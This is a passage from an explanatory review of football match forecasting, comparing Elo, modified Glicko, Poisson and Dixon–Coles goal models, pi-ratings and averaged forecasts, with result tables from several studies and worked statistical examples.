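The weighting of matches also affects the comparison, because the modified Glicko was fitted with extra weight on international matches, whereas the goal models were fitted to the same equally weighted criterion that the test used. Shelopugin and Sirotkin conclude that the comparison is conservative, because their system was fitted to one criterion and tested on another. That is reasonable for all matches together, but for international matches alone the weighting favours their system. A weight of four raised those matches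 from 2.7% of the total to about 10%, before any discount for age. Nobody has checked how much the goal models would gain from the same weighting.

### National teams

National teams have a similar problem between confederations, because most of their matches are against teams from the same continent and most of the others are at the World Cup. The modified Glicko therefore gives each confederation its own starting rating. The estimates range from 1,153 points below Europe's for Oceania to 415 points above it for South America.

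| Forecaster | All matches (3,637) | Final tournaments (592) |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.5106 | 0.5820 |
| Independent Poisson | 0.5195 | 0.5814 |
| Dixon–Coles | 0.5195 | 0.5803 |
| Score-dependent rates | 0.5189 | 0.5802 |
| Modified Glicko | 0.5001 | 0.5447 |

Here the goal models did worse than Elo over all matches. The modified Glicko beat Elo by 0.0106 (interval 0.0063 to 0.0145) and the best goal model by 0.0188 (0.0127 to 0.0248). Its lead over Elo grew to 0.037 in the World Cup and continental championships, but the interval is wide (0.020 to 0.053) because there were only 592 matches.

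The confederation levels explain part of this. Removing them and re-estimating the other settings raised the log loss by 0.004 over all matches and by 0.021 in final tournaments. These increases are less than half the overall gap to Elo and a little over half the gap in final tournaments, so other parts of the system must have helped more here than in international club football.

The goal model's features suit clubs better than national teams, so its poor results here are unsurprising. The national teams in the data average about four matches a year, so a team's last ten matches cover more than two years and its last 30 about seven. The features also count goals without adjusting for the opponent, and some teams in qualifying groups have very weak defences. Penn and Donnelly had the same problem when San Marino's results distorted their estimate of Cyprus. Less than 1% of the training matches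 were between national teams, so LightGBM learned mostly from club matches.

Elo did better for national teams with a K-factor of 80, more than twice the best value for clubs. National teams change a good deal in the months between matches, and a large K lets their ratings catch up.

Shelopugin and Sirotkin also list changes that failed. The log loss didn't fall when they gave important matches a larger effect on the ratings, as FIFA's ranking does, or when they gave less weight to matches in which a team had already qualified. Letting bigger wins move the ratings further was no better than making every rating change larger. Separate starting ratings and home advantages for each country fitted the training matches more closely but did not improve the forecasts. Giving tournament hosts about 2.5 times the usual home bonus made the forecasts worse. The test set had fewer than 4,000 matches,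 so small benefits could have gone unnoticed.

### A rating system with a goal model inside

In domestic football, the modified Glicko is as accurate as the goal model, but it uses that model's expected total goals, so the result doesn't compare ratings and goals independently. The total doesn't show which club is stronger, but it improves the draw probabilities and the allowance for home advantage.

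Removing the expected total raises the log loss over all club matches by 0.0019 to 0.0021, depending on whether the other settings are re-estimated. The modified Glicko's log loss would then be between 0.5855 and 0.5857. That is about 0.002 worse than the goal model with score-dependent rates, and also worse than the simplest goal model, independent Poisson. There is no published interval for this comparison, but the intervals for the full system against the goal models are only about ±0.00045, so the difference is very probably real. It is small, equivalent to misjudging Redhaven's chances by about three and a half percentage points.

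The international results also hold without the expected total. In international club matches, the modified Glicko's log loss would be about 0.557 without it, still well below the goal models' 0.563. For national teams, removing it raised the log loss by only 0.0004 once the other settings were adjusted.

On domestic club matches, a model of recent goals seems slightly more accurate than a good rating system that uses only results. Both are clearly more accurate than basic Elo. Across countries and continents, a good estimate of each league's level matters more than modelling goals.

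### Missing contenders

Elo's poor result also needs qualifying, because Shelopugin and Sirotkin did not try giving clubs different starting ratings by league, which Elo's formula allows. When they removed these starting ratings from the modified Glicko, it performed only as well as Elo in international matches. If adding them to Elo brought a similar gain, Elo would score about 0.555 and beat the goal models in those matches. This is a guess based on an ablation of a different system, but it would be easy to test.

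Starting ratings would not help Elo much in domestic matches, where it trailed the modified Glicko by 0.0063. The components in the ablation table other than home advantage account for about 0.004 of this gap if their effects add up. League-specific settings may explain some of the rest. In the modified Glicko, home advantage adds about 76 rating points in the median first division and nearly 350 in Nigeria, while Elo gives every home side 100 points.

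That bonus may also be out of date. Shelopugin and Sirotkin chose it using seasons back to 2000, when home advantage was larger, but when they fitted the modified Glicko, they halved the weight of a match for about every 3.4 seasons of age. Using 100 points where 76 would be right makes the forecast's score about 0.0008 worse in an even match. An Elo system with a recent, separate home bonus for each league would be a fairer comparison.

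The comparison omits the goal model that most people mean by Dixon–Coles, which fits an attack and defence strength for each club. Shelopugin and Sirotkin applied only its correction for low scores, to expected goals based on recent form. It isn't obvious which kind of goal model would do better. Fitted strengths account for the quality of past opponents and can use more than the last 30 matches. LightGBM can use rest days and the type of tournament, and find patterns that a simple formula would miss.

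Fitted strengths would also not solve the problem of clubs that rarely meet. In the new Champions League format, each of the 36 clubs plays eight opponents, so only 144 of the 630 possible pairings take place. Winkelmann and colleagues could not fit a separate strength for clubs missing from the data used to fit their model, so they used Elo differences in their Dixon–Coles model instead. Elo ratings in the 2024/25 league phase ranged from 1446 to 2060, so a forecaster who gave all the clubs the same starting strength would make very large errors.

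Other recent studies only partly fill these gaps. *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* comes closest to testing an Elo that works across leagues. It uses the published Club Elo ratings, which put European clubs on one scale. These ratings forecast far better than base rates, even though the study froze them on 1 September for the whole season. But the study doesn't use a goal-based model to forecast win, draw and loss probabilities, and its 600 matches are not the ones in the larger comparison, so their scores can't be compared directly. Nguyen and Tran compare versions of Glicko-2 with each other and with betting odds, while Macrì-Demartino and colleagues compare goal models only with other goal models. No study has yet tested a league-aware Elo against a full attack-and-defence model on the same matches.

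## What did earlier comparisons find, and why do they differ?

Earlier comparisons of result-based and goal-based models ranged from finding no real difference to finding a clear advantage for goals. Egidi and Torelli, in *Comparing Goal-Based and Result-Based Approaches in Modelling Football Outcomes*, describe the debate as still open, though they note general agreement that forecast quality should settle it. Much of the disagreement arises because studies that switched from results to goals usually changed something else too.

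### Goals as inputs and goals as outcomes

A forecaster has to decide which past data to use and what to predict. A model can use a club's past goals without predicting the next score, or predict the next score from past wins and defeats.

Goddard (2005), in *Regression models for forecasting goals and match results in association football*, varied these choices separately on 25 years of English league football. A bivariate Poisson regression predicted both sides' goals, and an ordered probit predicted a win, draw or loss directly. The best forecasts came from a hybrid that predicted results from past goals. The differences were small, and the gap between predicting goals and predicting results was not significant.

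The hybrid's success makes sense because an ordered probit fits the frequency of draws directly. A model that predicts scores gets its draw probability by adding up the probabilities of 0–0, 1–1 and so on, so any error in the assumed distribution affects that probability. The differences were small, so Goddard's finding only hints that past goals are useful mainly for measuring how strong the clubs are, and that a forecaster who needs just the result gains little by modelling the next score.

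### Elo against six benchmarks

Hvattum and Arntzen (2010), in *Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football*, trained their models on earlier seasons and tested them on the eight seasons from 2000/01 to 2007/08. They used ordinary Elo and a version that also accounted for the margin of victory. For both, an ordered logit converted the rating difference into probabilities, so the forecasts didn't depend on the draw rate implied by Elo's formula.

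Two of the six benchmarks were very simple. One gave the three results equal probabilities, and the other used the frequencies of past results. Two more were regressions based on Goddard's work. The last two converted bookmakers' odds into probabilities, one from the average odds and the other from the highest odds on offer. Both versions of Elo beat the first four benchmarks but did significantly worse than the two based on odds.

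Only the Goddard regressions could use past goals explicitly, and they seem to have predicted the result instead of the score. The odds presumably reflect goals too, along with everything else bookmakers know. The study therefore probably didn't include a count-based model, which makes it a poor guide to whether Elo beats one. It compared ways of summarising a club's past. Elo may have won because it adjusts every result for the strength of the opponent, which a simple average of recent results or goals doesn't do. Goals could still be the better input, as Goddard found, because a good method can make up for poorer data.

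### Changing only what the model predicts

Koopman and Lit ran a more direct test. They forecast 14,924 matches from the top divisions of six countries between 2009/10 and 2015/16, using the ten previous seasons for estimation. They built three versions of their score-driven model, which updates each team's strength after every match. The first version uses both teams' goals, the second only the goal difference, and the third only the result.

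This is the cleanest available test of whether goals contain extra information, because the three versions differ only in how much of the score they use. For a 3–2 home win, the first uses the full score, the second only the margin of +1, and the third only the fact that the home team won. All three use the same matches, updating method, way of setting starting values and schedule for re-estimating the constants. In most other comparisons, the model that uses goals also tracks changes in strength differently, so it is impossible to tell which difference helped.

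The table gives the ranked probability score (RPS) for each version. Lower is better.

| League | Both sides' goals | Goal difference | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 0.1984 | 0.1981 | 0.1996 |
| Germany | 0.2089 | 0.2089 | 0.2103 |
| Spain | 0.1916 | 0.1918 | 0.1929 |
| Italy | 0.2005 | 0.2007 | 0.2019 |
| France | 0.2060 | 0.2059 | 0.2067 |
| Netherlands | 0.1936 | 0.1941 | 0.1934 |
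| Average | 0.1998 | 0.1999 | 0.2008 |

The result-only version was significantly worse than the league's best model in England, Germany, Spain and Italy. In France the gap was not significant, and in the Netherlands it was slightly ahead, though the difference was well within the noise.

Dividing the gaps by the published test statistics gives a standard error of about 0.0005 or 0.0006 for one league. Over all six leagues, the average advantage of using both sides' goals is 0.0010, with a standard error of roughly 0.00024. An advantage of four standard errors is very unlikely to be luck, but it is small. Moving about three percentage points from an away win to a home win in a perfect forecast would worsen its score by the same amount. Shelopugin and Sirotkin's rating system trailed their best goal model without expected goals by a similar margin.

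Koopman and Lit conclude that the model of both sides' goals forecasts best. The evidence that it beats the model of goal difference is much weaker than the evidence that either beats the model of results. The scores of the two goal-based models differ by only 0.0001 on average. The model of both sides' goals did better in three leagues, the goal-difference model did better in two, and they tied to four decimal places in Germany.

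The journal version of the study, published in 2019, adds a betting simulation. Koopman and Lit found that the goal-difference model was the most successful in the simulation, although the model of goal pairs still gave the most accurate forecasts. A model can be slightly less accurate overall and still lead to better bets, because a forecasting score counts every match, while a betting simulation counts only the bets chosen using the model and weights them by the odds.

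Betting returns are also very noisy. If a gambler places 1,000 one-pound bets at decimal odds of 3.00, each with a one-in-three chance of winning, the average return has a standard error of about 4.5 pence per pound. Two models with nearly identical forecasts could easily differ by several pence per pound through luck, so the betting result is a weak reason to prefer the goal difference.

Even this test changes the model as well as the data. The versions that use goals give each team an attacking and a defensive strength, but the result-only version gives each team a single strength, because wins and losses can't separate attack from defence. So the advantage of 0.0010 could come from the second strength instead of the extra information in the goals.

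### One strength per team

Ley, Van de Wiele and Van Eetvelde (2019), in *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength*, help to answer this objection because two of their goal models also give each team only one strength. If r₁ and r₂ are the strengths of the home and away sides, h is the home advantage and c sets the general level of scoring, the expected goals are

μ₁ = exp(c + r₁ + h − r₂)

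μ₂ = exp(c + r₂ − r₁ − h)

In the model, a stronger team's expected goals rise by the same factor as its opponent's fall. The product of the two teams' expected goals is therefore exp(2c) in every match, so all even matches have the same expected total, whether the teams play cautiously or openly.

Ley and colleagues compared ten models. Four were Poisson models, with independent or correlated goals and one or two strengths per team. Three predicted the result directly: the Bradley–Terry model with cut-points for draws, the Thurstone–Mosteller model (which is similar but uses a normal curve), and Davidson's version of Bradley–Terry. The last three were these same result models with more weight on big wins. They fitted all ten by maximum likelihood and gave old matches less weight, trying a range of half-lives for each model and reporting the best.

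They forecast 3,300 Premier League matches from the 2008/09 to 2017/18 seasons, using the previous two years of matches for each forecast. They left out the first five rounds of each season because there was too little information about promoted clubs. They also forecast 4,268 competitive matches between national teams from 2008 to 2017, using the previous eight years of matches.

| Model | RPS, Premier League | RPS, national teams |
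|---|---|---|
| Bivariate Poisson, one strength | 0.1953 | 0.1651 |
| Independent Poisson, one strength | 0.1954 | 0.1653 |
| Independent Poisson, attack and defence | 0.1961 | 0.1656 |
| Bivariate Poisson, attack and defence | 0.1961 | 0.1656 |
| Thurstone–Mosteller | 0.1985 | 0.1658 |
| Bradley–Terry–Davidson | 0.1985 | 0.1660 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.1986 | 0.1659 |
| Thurstone–Mosteller, big wins weighted | 0.2000 | 0.1672 |
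| Bradley–Terry–Davidson, big wins weighted | 0.2000 | 0.1681 |
| Bradley–Terry, big wins weighted | 0.2003 | 0.1674 |

The bivariate Poisson model with one strength per team ranked first for both clubs and national teams. The independent Poisson model with one strength per team has as many parameters as the Bradley–Terry model, so its lead of 0.0032 in the Premier League must come from using goals, together with the Poisson assumption that turns them into estimates, rather than from extra parameters.

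Ley and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the noise was similar to that in Koopman and Lit's English matches, the standard error for 3,300 matches would be about 0.0006, and a gap of 0.0032 would be more than five standard errors. Even if the noise was twice as large, the gap would still be hard to explain by luck.

The evidence for national teams is much weaker. The best Poisson model beat the best result model by only 0.0007, about one and a half standard errors on the same assumption. We can't conclude much from that gap, or from the gap of 0.0008 in the Premier League between models with one strength per team and models with two. The bivariate model beat the independent one by only 0.0001 or 0.0002, which Ley and colleagues explain by noting that the estimated covariance between the two sides' goals was close to zero.

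### Why weighting big wins failed

In both sets of matches, the models that gave extra weight to big wins came last. At face value, this suggests that using winning margins doesn't improve forecasts, or even makes them worse, which would contradict the success of the Poisson models.

The weighting method is a more likely cause. Ley and colleagues multiplied each match's contribution to the log-likelihood by the base-2 logarithm of one plus the goal difference. A win by one goal counts once, a win by three counts twice and a win by seven counts three times. A draw counts once.

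Counting wins more than once makes draws look rarer than they are. In a league where every match was like Redhaven against Eastmere, with 1.6 and 1.1 expected goals, 24.9% of matches would end in draws. A model fitted to the weighted matches would forecast only about 19%, because that would be the share of draws after weighting. If the probability taken from draws were split equally between the two sides, the RPS would rise by about 0.0008, or half of the extra loss in the Premier League.

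A second problem is that the margin only changes how much a win counts. A 5–0 win counts as about two and a half ordinary wins, whereas a Poisson model compares the margin with the one it predicted. Fitting the draw parameter separately on unweighted matches would remove the first problem, but Ley and colleagues didn't test this.

### How much more a score reveals

Fisher information is the usual measure of how much information about strength is lost by using only a match's result. If each match provides twice as much information, half as many matches give the same precision.

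In the independent Poisson model with one strength per team, the information that a score provides about the gap in strength equals the total expected goals, which is 2.7 if each team is expected to score 1.35. Knowing only whether the match was won, drawn or lost provides 2.09, or 77% as much, so 100 scores provide about as much information as 129 results.

Scores have a larger advantage over results in uneven matches. If the two sides are expected to score 2.25 and 0.81 goals, the favourite wins 70% of the time, and the result contains only about 60% of the information in the score. A win by a strong favourite is expected, so it reveals little, but the score still distinguishes a 5–0 win from a 1–0 win.

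Goals should therefore help most when a forecaster has few matches to estimate team strengths from. This may be one reason the advantage was larger in Ley and colleagues' Premier League test, which used two years of data, than in Koopman and Lit's. The tests also differ in other ways, including how strengths change and which rounds they cover.

The same model explains why forecasts based on the full score were hardly any better than those based on the goal difference in Koopman and Lit's study. When each team has a single strength, only the margin changes the estimate of that strength, so wins by 1–0 and 3–2 have the same effect. The total number of goals helps to show how open the teams' matches are, but once the general level of scoring is known, it adds nothing about which side is stronger.

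These calculations assume that the Poisson model is right, so in practice they are an upper limit. A side that leads 3–0 may rest its best players, and a very weak defence can inflate an average opponent's goals, as San Marino's did in Penn and Donnelly's data. Ley and colleagues found that goals improved forecasts less for national teams than for clubs, although in theory they should help more because national teams play many uneven matches. Heavy wins over very weak teams may be poorer evidence of strength than the Poisson distribution implies.

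### How strengths change matters more

Koopman and Lit also tested older ways of fitting their models, so we can compare the effect of using goals with the effects of other choices. The table gives the average change in RPS over the six leagues. All comparisons except those in the last two rows use the bivariate Poisson model.

| Choice | Average improvement in RPS |
|---|---|
| Score-driven strengths instead of fixed strengths | 0.0057 |
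| Starting strengths from the first season instead of estimating them with the constants | 0.0029 |
| Score-driven strengths instead of refitting with less weight on old matches | 0.0021 |
| Score-driven model instead of a state-space model | 0.0006 |
| Both sides' goals instead of the result | 0.0010 |
| Both sides' goals instead of the goal difference | 0.0001 |

Letting team strengths change over time improved the forecasts nearly six times as much as using goals instead of results did. Choosing starting values carelessly worsened the forecasts almost three times as much as ignoring goals did.

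Comparisons probably disagree mainly because some use different methods to estimate team strengths in the result and goal models. In all six leagues, the result-only model with score-driven strengths beat the goal model that Koopman and Lit refitted with less weight on old matches. A researcher who compared only those two would have concluded that results are better than goals for forecasting. Using the same method for both models would have shown that goals are better.

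When the method is the same for both, the advantage of goals averages 0.0010 whether the model uses fixed strengths, less weight on old matches or score-driven strengths. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on one particular way of tracking form, though the three figures come from the same matches and aren't independent confirmations.

Hvattum and Arntzen's findings fit this pattern. Elo updates after every match and accounts for the opponent, and those advantages could easily outweigh the benefit a regression gets from past goals. In the 2026 test on club matches around the world, Elo was instead at a disadvantage because it had to use the same starting rating and home bonus everywhere, while the other models could adapt to each league.

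### Tuning, scoring and sample size

Unequal tuning can also make the wrong model look best. Ley and colleagues tried the same set of half-lives for every model, from 30 days to two years for clubs, but they chose each model's half-life by its score on the test matches. All ten models therefore benefited from hindsight, and small differences between them may reflect which one benefited most. The large gap between the Poisson and result models in the Premier League is less likely to have arisen this way, since hindsight would have to favour one whole family of models.

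*Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (Tsokos, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) compared several extensions of the Bradley–Terry model with a hierarchical Poisson model, using data from 52 leagues in 35 countries, and concluded that the two approaches predicted results about equally well. The study used sophisticated versions of both. The hierarchical model assumes that teams' strengths come from a common distribution, which pulls poorly measured strengths towards the average. Some of the Bradley–Terry models add a penalty to the likelihood, which discourages extreme estimates in much the same way.

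That conclusion need not conflict with Koopman and Lit's. One study could call the models similar despite an advantage worth three percentage points on an average match, while another, with almost 15,000 matches and a paired test, could find the same advantage significant. Extensions of the Bradley–Terry model can also use information besides past results, which would reduce the advantage of modelling goals.

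The choice of scoring rule is less likely to explain the disagreements. Koopman and Lit, like Ley and colleagues, used RPS, which gives little weight to errors in the draw probability. Log loss would probably favour result models somewhat, since they fit draws directly. But an RPS advantage of 0.0010 from better estimates of strength corresponds to about 0.003 in log loss for a match like Redhaven against Milbrook. Leaving out the Dixon–Coles correction, which mostly adjusts draw probabilities, worsened the score by only 0.0005 in Redhaven's match against Eastmere. Errors of that size would narrow the gap but not reverse it.

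Sample size matters because the effect is small. With the noise in Koopman and Lit's data, the difference in RPS between a goal model and a result model has a standard error of about 0.0014 over a 380-match season. Even if using goals improves the RPS by 0.0010, the result model would have the better RPS in about a quarter of seasons.

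## Does combining ratings with goal information improve forecasts?

Averaging a rating system's forecasts with a goal model's has worked well in domestic football, where it improved log loss more than ten times as much as the Dixon–Coles correction did. Forecasters can also build goal margins into a rating, or feed ratings into a goal model. The evidence that these methods help is weaker, largely because few studies compare the combined model with the same model without the extra information.

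### Ratings that learn from the margin

The simplest way to use margins in Elo is to increase the K-factor after a big win. Constantinou and Fenton (2013), in *Determining the level of ability of football teams by dynamic ratings*, describe the version that Hvattum and Arntzen used:

K = k₀ × (1 + goal difference)^λ

With k₀ = 10 and λ = 1, K is 10 after a draw, 20 after a one-goal win and 50 after a four-goal win. If Redhaven have an expected score of 0.76, a 1–0 win adds 4.8 points to their rating and a 4–0 win adds 12.

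This rule exaggerates the difference between strong and weak teams, because favourites usually win by more goals than they lose by. For example, if goals follow independent Poisson distributions, a side with 2.25 expected goals against an opponent with 0.81 has an average score of 0.79. K averages 33 when the favourite wins and 24 when it loses, so the favourite gains about two points per match even if the ratings correctly imply an expected score of 0.79. If the two sides kept playing each other, the rating gap would settle at about 320 points instead of the correct 230.

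Refitting the scale before forecasting, as Hvattum and Arntzen's ordered logit does, can correct much of this exaggeration, but not the noise from unusually large scores. For example, a team that beats San Marino 8–0 gets a K of 90 even though the win was expected.

Szczecinski's *G-Elo* (2020) changes the score instead of K. It sorts results into ordered categories, such as a heavy defeat, narrow defeat, draw, narrow win and heavy win. Each category has a score δ and a parameter α that sets how common it is between equal teams. If z is the rating gap in suitable units, the probability of each category is proportional to

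exp(α + δz)

The rating then changes by K times the difference between the actual and expected scores, as in Elo. A favourite's heavy wins raise both its actual and expected scores, so a correctly rated favourite gains nothing on average.

Suppose the five scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and Redhaven's expected score is again 0.76. A narrow win now scores slightly less than expected:

| Update rule | Change after 1–0 | Change after 4–0 |
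|---|---|---|
| Elo, K = 20 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Elo, K = 10 × (1 + goal difference) | +4.8 | +12.0 |
| Graded scores, K = 20 | −0.2 | +4.8 |

With equally spaced scores like these, a forecaster can keep Elo's formula for the expected score. But Szczecinski shows that this implies particular frequencies for the five categories. Two equal teams would draw 37.5% of their matches, and each would win heavily only 6.25% of the time. If both sides have 1.35 expected goals, the Poisson model gives a 26% chance of a draw and a 17% chance for each side of winning by two or more goals. Fitting the parameters to real match scores avoids this mismatch. If the model treats the two sides symmetrically, three parameters are enough for the five categories.

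### Pi-ratings

Constantinou and Fenton's pi-ratings predict the goal difference directly. Each club has a home rating and an away rating, both starting at zero. A rating R corresponds to an expected margin against an average opponent of

10^(|R|/3) − 1

goals, which is positive or negative according to the sign of R. In their example, a home side rated 1.6 plays visitors with an away rating of −1.2. The home side should beat an average opponent by 2.41 goals, and the visitors should lose to one by 1.51, so the predicted margin is 3.93. The home side wins 4–1, which is 0.93 goals short of the prediction, and its rating falls.

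The size of the fall depends on two learning rates. The system first shrinks the error of 0.93 to 3 × log₁₀(1 + 0.93), or 0.85. With the rates that predicted best in the Premier League from 1997/98 to 2006/07, the home rating falls by 3.5% of the shrunken error, from 1.60 to 1.57. The club's away rating falls by 70% as much, from 0.40 to 0.38.

The second rate matters little over most of its range. Lowering it from 70% to 5% raised the average squared error in the goal difference only from 2.62 to 2.65, but at 100% the error rose to 2.78. A club's two ratings then always change by the same amount and never separate, so they can't reflect home advantage.

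The logarithm limits the effect of extreme scores. A result six goals better than predicted moves a rating only 40% more than one that is three goals better. Constantinou and Fenton chose the logarithm because winning matters more than adding to a lead, but it reduces the effect of large prediction errors whatever the result and gives no special weight to winning. For example, a side expected to win by one goal loses as much rating for a 0–0 draw as it gains for a 2–0 win. Constantinou and Fenton acknowledge as a weakness that the function is only one of many possibilities.

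Constantinou and Fenton had recommended the ranked probability score (RPS) a year earlier, but they compared pi-ratings with Elo by simulated betting. Over five Premier League seasons, pi-ratings did considerably better than both of Hvattum and Arntzen's versions of Elo. Betting with pi-ratings made a profit of £57.62 on 1,887 one-pound bets at the best odds available, or about 3.1 pence per pound. With average winning odds of 3.14, the standard error is at least 3.4 pence per pound, so the profit could easily be luck. The bets lost money in two of the five seasons.

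Even if pi-ratings are better than Elo, their use of goal margins may not be the reason. They also give each club its own home advantage, and the simulation didn't test that separately.

Tests with scoring rules have been less encouraging. Nguyen and Tran's margin adjustment hardly changed their three-way forecasts, and Shelopugin and Sirotkin found that adjusting for margin in national team matches helped no more than making a larger rating change after every match. Both samples were small. In a much larger sample, Koopman and Lit found a clear but small benefit from using goals. Their model compares each score with the score it predicted, which seems a better way to put margins into a rating than multiplying K.

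### Ratings as inputs to goal models

A rating can help a goal model to allow for the strength of past opponents. Gilch and Müller (2018), in *On Elo based prediction models for the FIFA Worldcup 2018*, fitted two regressions for each national team. The first predicts how many goals the team scores against an opponent with a given Elo rating, and the second predicts how many it concedes:

expected goals scored = exp(α₀ + α₁ × opponent's rating)

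expected goals conceded = exp(β₀ + β₁ × opponent's rating)

To forecast Germany's goals against Brazil, the model averages the goals Germany should score against a team with Brazil's rating and the goals Brazil should concede to a team with Germany's rating. Two teams with the same rating can therefore have different attacks and defences, and scoring five goals against a very weak team doesn't by itself make an attack look strong.

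Gilch and Müller tried four ways of turning these averages into scores. The simplest used independent Poisson distributions. A nested version drew the stronger side's goals first and then let the weaker side's average depend on them. They simulated each tournament 100,000 times and calculated an RPS from how far each team progressed, adding it up over all teams:

| Version | 2010 World Cup | 2014 World Cup |
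|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson | 5.05 | 5.48 |
| Nested Poisson | 4.93 | 5.42 |
| Bivariate Poisson | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Bivariate Poisson with extra draws | 5.08 | 5.48 |

The nested version had the best RPS in both tournaments, but its lead over independent Poisson was only about 1–2%, and two tournaments is a small sample. All four versions use Elo, so the table doesn't show whether Elo helped.

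The models also needed a lot of manual adjustment. Gilch and Müller used only matches on neutral ground, and these were so few that they went back to 2000 for the first tournament and 2002 for the second to get enough data. For the 2018 forecast they dropped France's matches before 2012, partly because the team's chaotic 2010 World Cup had spoiled the fit. They also tried adding qualifying matches with an allowance for home advantage, but rejected that version as senseless because it gave almost every team a 2–6% chance of winning. A goal model with separate regressions for each team is hard to estimate from so few matches, even with a good rating as an input.

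Macrì Demartino and colleagues instead added the difference between two ratings to models that already had attack and defence strengths. They compared FIFA points with strengths from a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model. These are the Brier scores of their independent Poisson model:

| Matches | With FIFA points | With Bradley–Terry–Davidson strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 World Cup, group stage | 0.622 | 0.623 |
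| 2022 World Cup, knockout stage | 0.543 | 0.527 |
| 2023 Africa Cup, group stage | 0.670 | 0.677 |
| 2023 Africa Cup, knockout stage | 0.670 | 0.656 |

They conclude that the Bradley–Terry–Davidson strengths are especially useful when teams are closely matched. But each knockout stage had only 16 matches, and the correlation between the two ratings was at least 0.90. The Africa Cup scores are also close to 0.667, the score for giving every result a probability of one third. The study again had no version without a rating, so it can't show that adding a rating improved the forecasts.

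Shelopugin and Sirotkin's rating system, which combines ratings and goal information in the opposite way, provides better evidence. It forecast club matches better with the goal model's expected total than without it.

### The prediction challenges

In the public Soccer Prediction Challenges, entrants forecast matches before they are played. This prevents hindsight, but the test sets are small. The 2017 challenge supplied more than 200,000 past results and asked for forecasts of 206 future matches. If the noise were the same as in Koopman and Lit's data, the RPS difference between a goal model and a result model would have a standard error of about 0.002 over 206 matches, twice the average benefit they found from using goals.

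In *Forecasting Soccer Matches through Distributions*, Mendes-Neves, Baghoussi and colleagues (2025) describe their entry to the 2023 challenge. They used the two teams' Elo ratings to predict how many shots each side would take and the chance of scoring from each shot. They then simulated the shots many times and counted the results. Because the challenge data didn't include shots, they trained the shot models on a separate set of European league matches.

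The entry had an RPS of 0.216 in the competition and 0.201 on another test set, compared with about 0.198 for bookmakers on the latter. The two sets contain different matches, so the competition score isn't necessarily a sign of failure. Mendes-Neves and colleagues also found a systematic error in their draw probabilities, which may have made the forecasts somewhat less accurate.

In this design, the Elo ratings are the model's only information about a particular match, so it can't distinguish a cautious match from an open one. The shot model can turn ratings into scorelines, but it can't correct a wrong rating. According to Mendes-Neves and colleagues, a winning entry in 2017 used gradient-boosted trees, which can combine many more inputs.

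### Why picking the champion proves little

All four of Gilch and Müller's versions made Germany the favourite for the 2018 World Cup, with a 25.8–30.5% chance of winning. France, who won the tournament, had a 3.4–5.3% chance. Germany went out in the group stage, which had a forecast probability of only 7–9%.

In the independent Poisson version, the favourites had a 25.5% chance of winning in 2010, 21.8% in 2014 and 26.0% in 2018. None of them won, but even if those probabilities were exactly right, there was a 43% chance that none of the three would win.

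A correct pick would prove almost as little. Suppose one model gives the favourite a 30% chance of winning the World Cup and another gives it 17%. If that team wins, the evidence favours the first model by only 30 to 17. Even if the first model were exactly right, it would take nearly 60 World Cups on average, or more than 200 years, for the evidence to favour it by 20 to 1.

The independent version gave France a 5.3% chance of winning the World Cup. The nested version gave it 3.4%, barely more than the 3.1% France would have had if all 32 teams were equally likely to win. France's victory therefore favours the independent version, although the nested version had scored better in the two earlier tournaments. Scoring the forecasts for every match uses far more of the evidence, though one World Cup is still a small sample.

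### Why averages work

Suppose a rating system gives Redhaven a 60% chance of winning and a goal model gives them 40%. If Redhaven win, the two forecasts have log losses of 0.511 and 0.916, with a mean of 0.714. The average forecast of 50% has a lower log loss, 0.693. This is because log loss is convex, which means the loss for the average of two probabilities is never higher than the average of their losses.

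The same is true whatever the result, so an average of two forecasts can never score worse than the mean of their scores. It can still score worse than the better forecaster. The Brier score and RPS are convex too, and for the Brier score the gain has an exact formula. If p and q are the two forecasts, then

score of the average = mean of the two scores − ¼ × Σ(p − q)²

where the sum runs over the three results. The gain over the mean therefore depends only on how much the forecasts differ. Doubling every difference makes it four times as large. But the average beats the better forecaster only if this gain exceeds half the gap between their scores.

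Shelopugin and Sirotkin published Brier scores for their modified Glicko, their goal model with score-dependent rates and the average of the two, so we can also use the formula in reverse to calculate how much the two models' forecasts differed. The last column expresses this difference as a typical shift in probability between a home win and an away win, assuming both models give the same draw probability.

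| Matches | Glicko | Goal model | Mean of the scores | Averaged forecast | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic clubs | 0.5981 | 0.5981 | 0.5981 | 0.5942 | 9 points |
| International clubs | 0.5607 | 0.5714 | 0.5660 | 0.5602 | 11 points |
| National teams | 0.4964 | 0.5186 | 0.5075 | 0.4979 | 14 points |
| National teams, final tournaments | 0.5472 | 0.5947 | 0.5709 | 0.5568 | 17 points |

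A disagreement of nine percentage points is surprisingly large for two forecasters with the same average accuracy. Averaging their forecasts cancelled some of their errors and so lowered the log loss over all club matches to 0.5803, which is 0.0034 lower than Glicko alone (95% interval 0.0031 to 0.0036).

For national teams, the two models disagreed even more, but the goal model was so much worse than Glicko that an equal average gave it too much weight. The average had a log loss of 0.5016, compared with 0.5001 for Glicko alone, although the interval for the difference includes zero. Giving Glicko about 80% of the weight would have lowered the Brier score to 0.4947, slightly better than Glicko's own. But that weight was chosen using the test matches, and a forecaster would have to choose it using earlier ones.

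Shelopugin and Sirotkin suggest that the average works because Glicko summarises a club's whole history while the goal model describes its recent scoring. That is plausible, but they also built the two models very differently. Two models that used only results might also give different forecasts, and averaging them might help too. Nobody has compared the gains from these two kinds of averaging on the same matches, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from goals.

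### Adding squad values

The market value of a squad could contain information that results and goals do not. *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, published in September 2026, tests this with valuations from the website Transfermarkt, whose users help estimate what players are worth. It compares these valuations with Elo ratings fixed at the start of each season.

Across 1,394 matches, the Elo difference and the difference in the logarithm of squad value were highly correlated (0.877), but each still helped to explain results when the other was in the model. Elo's standardised coefficient was nearly twice squad value's for goal difference, but the two were almost equal for the difference in xG, a measure of shot quality.

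The study combined the measures both by putting them in one regression and by averaging the forecasts of two separate regressions. These are the scores on 600 later matches:

| Forecast | RPS | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.1973 | 0.932 |
| Squad value | 0.1953 | 0.928 |
| Both in one regression | 0.1954 | 0.926 |
| Equal average | 0.1943 | 0.923 |
| Average with estimated weights | 0.1948 | 0.925 |

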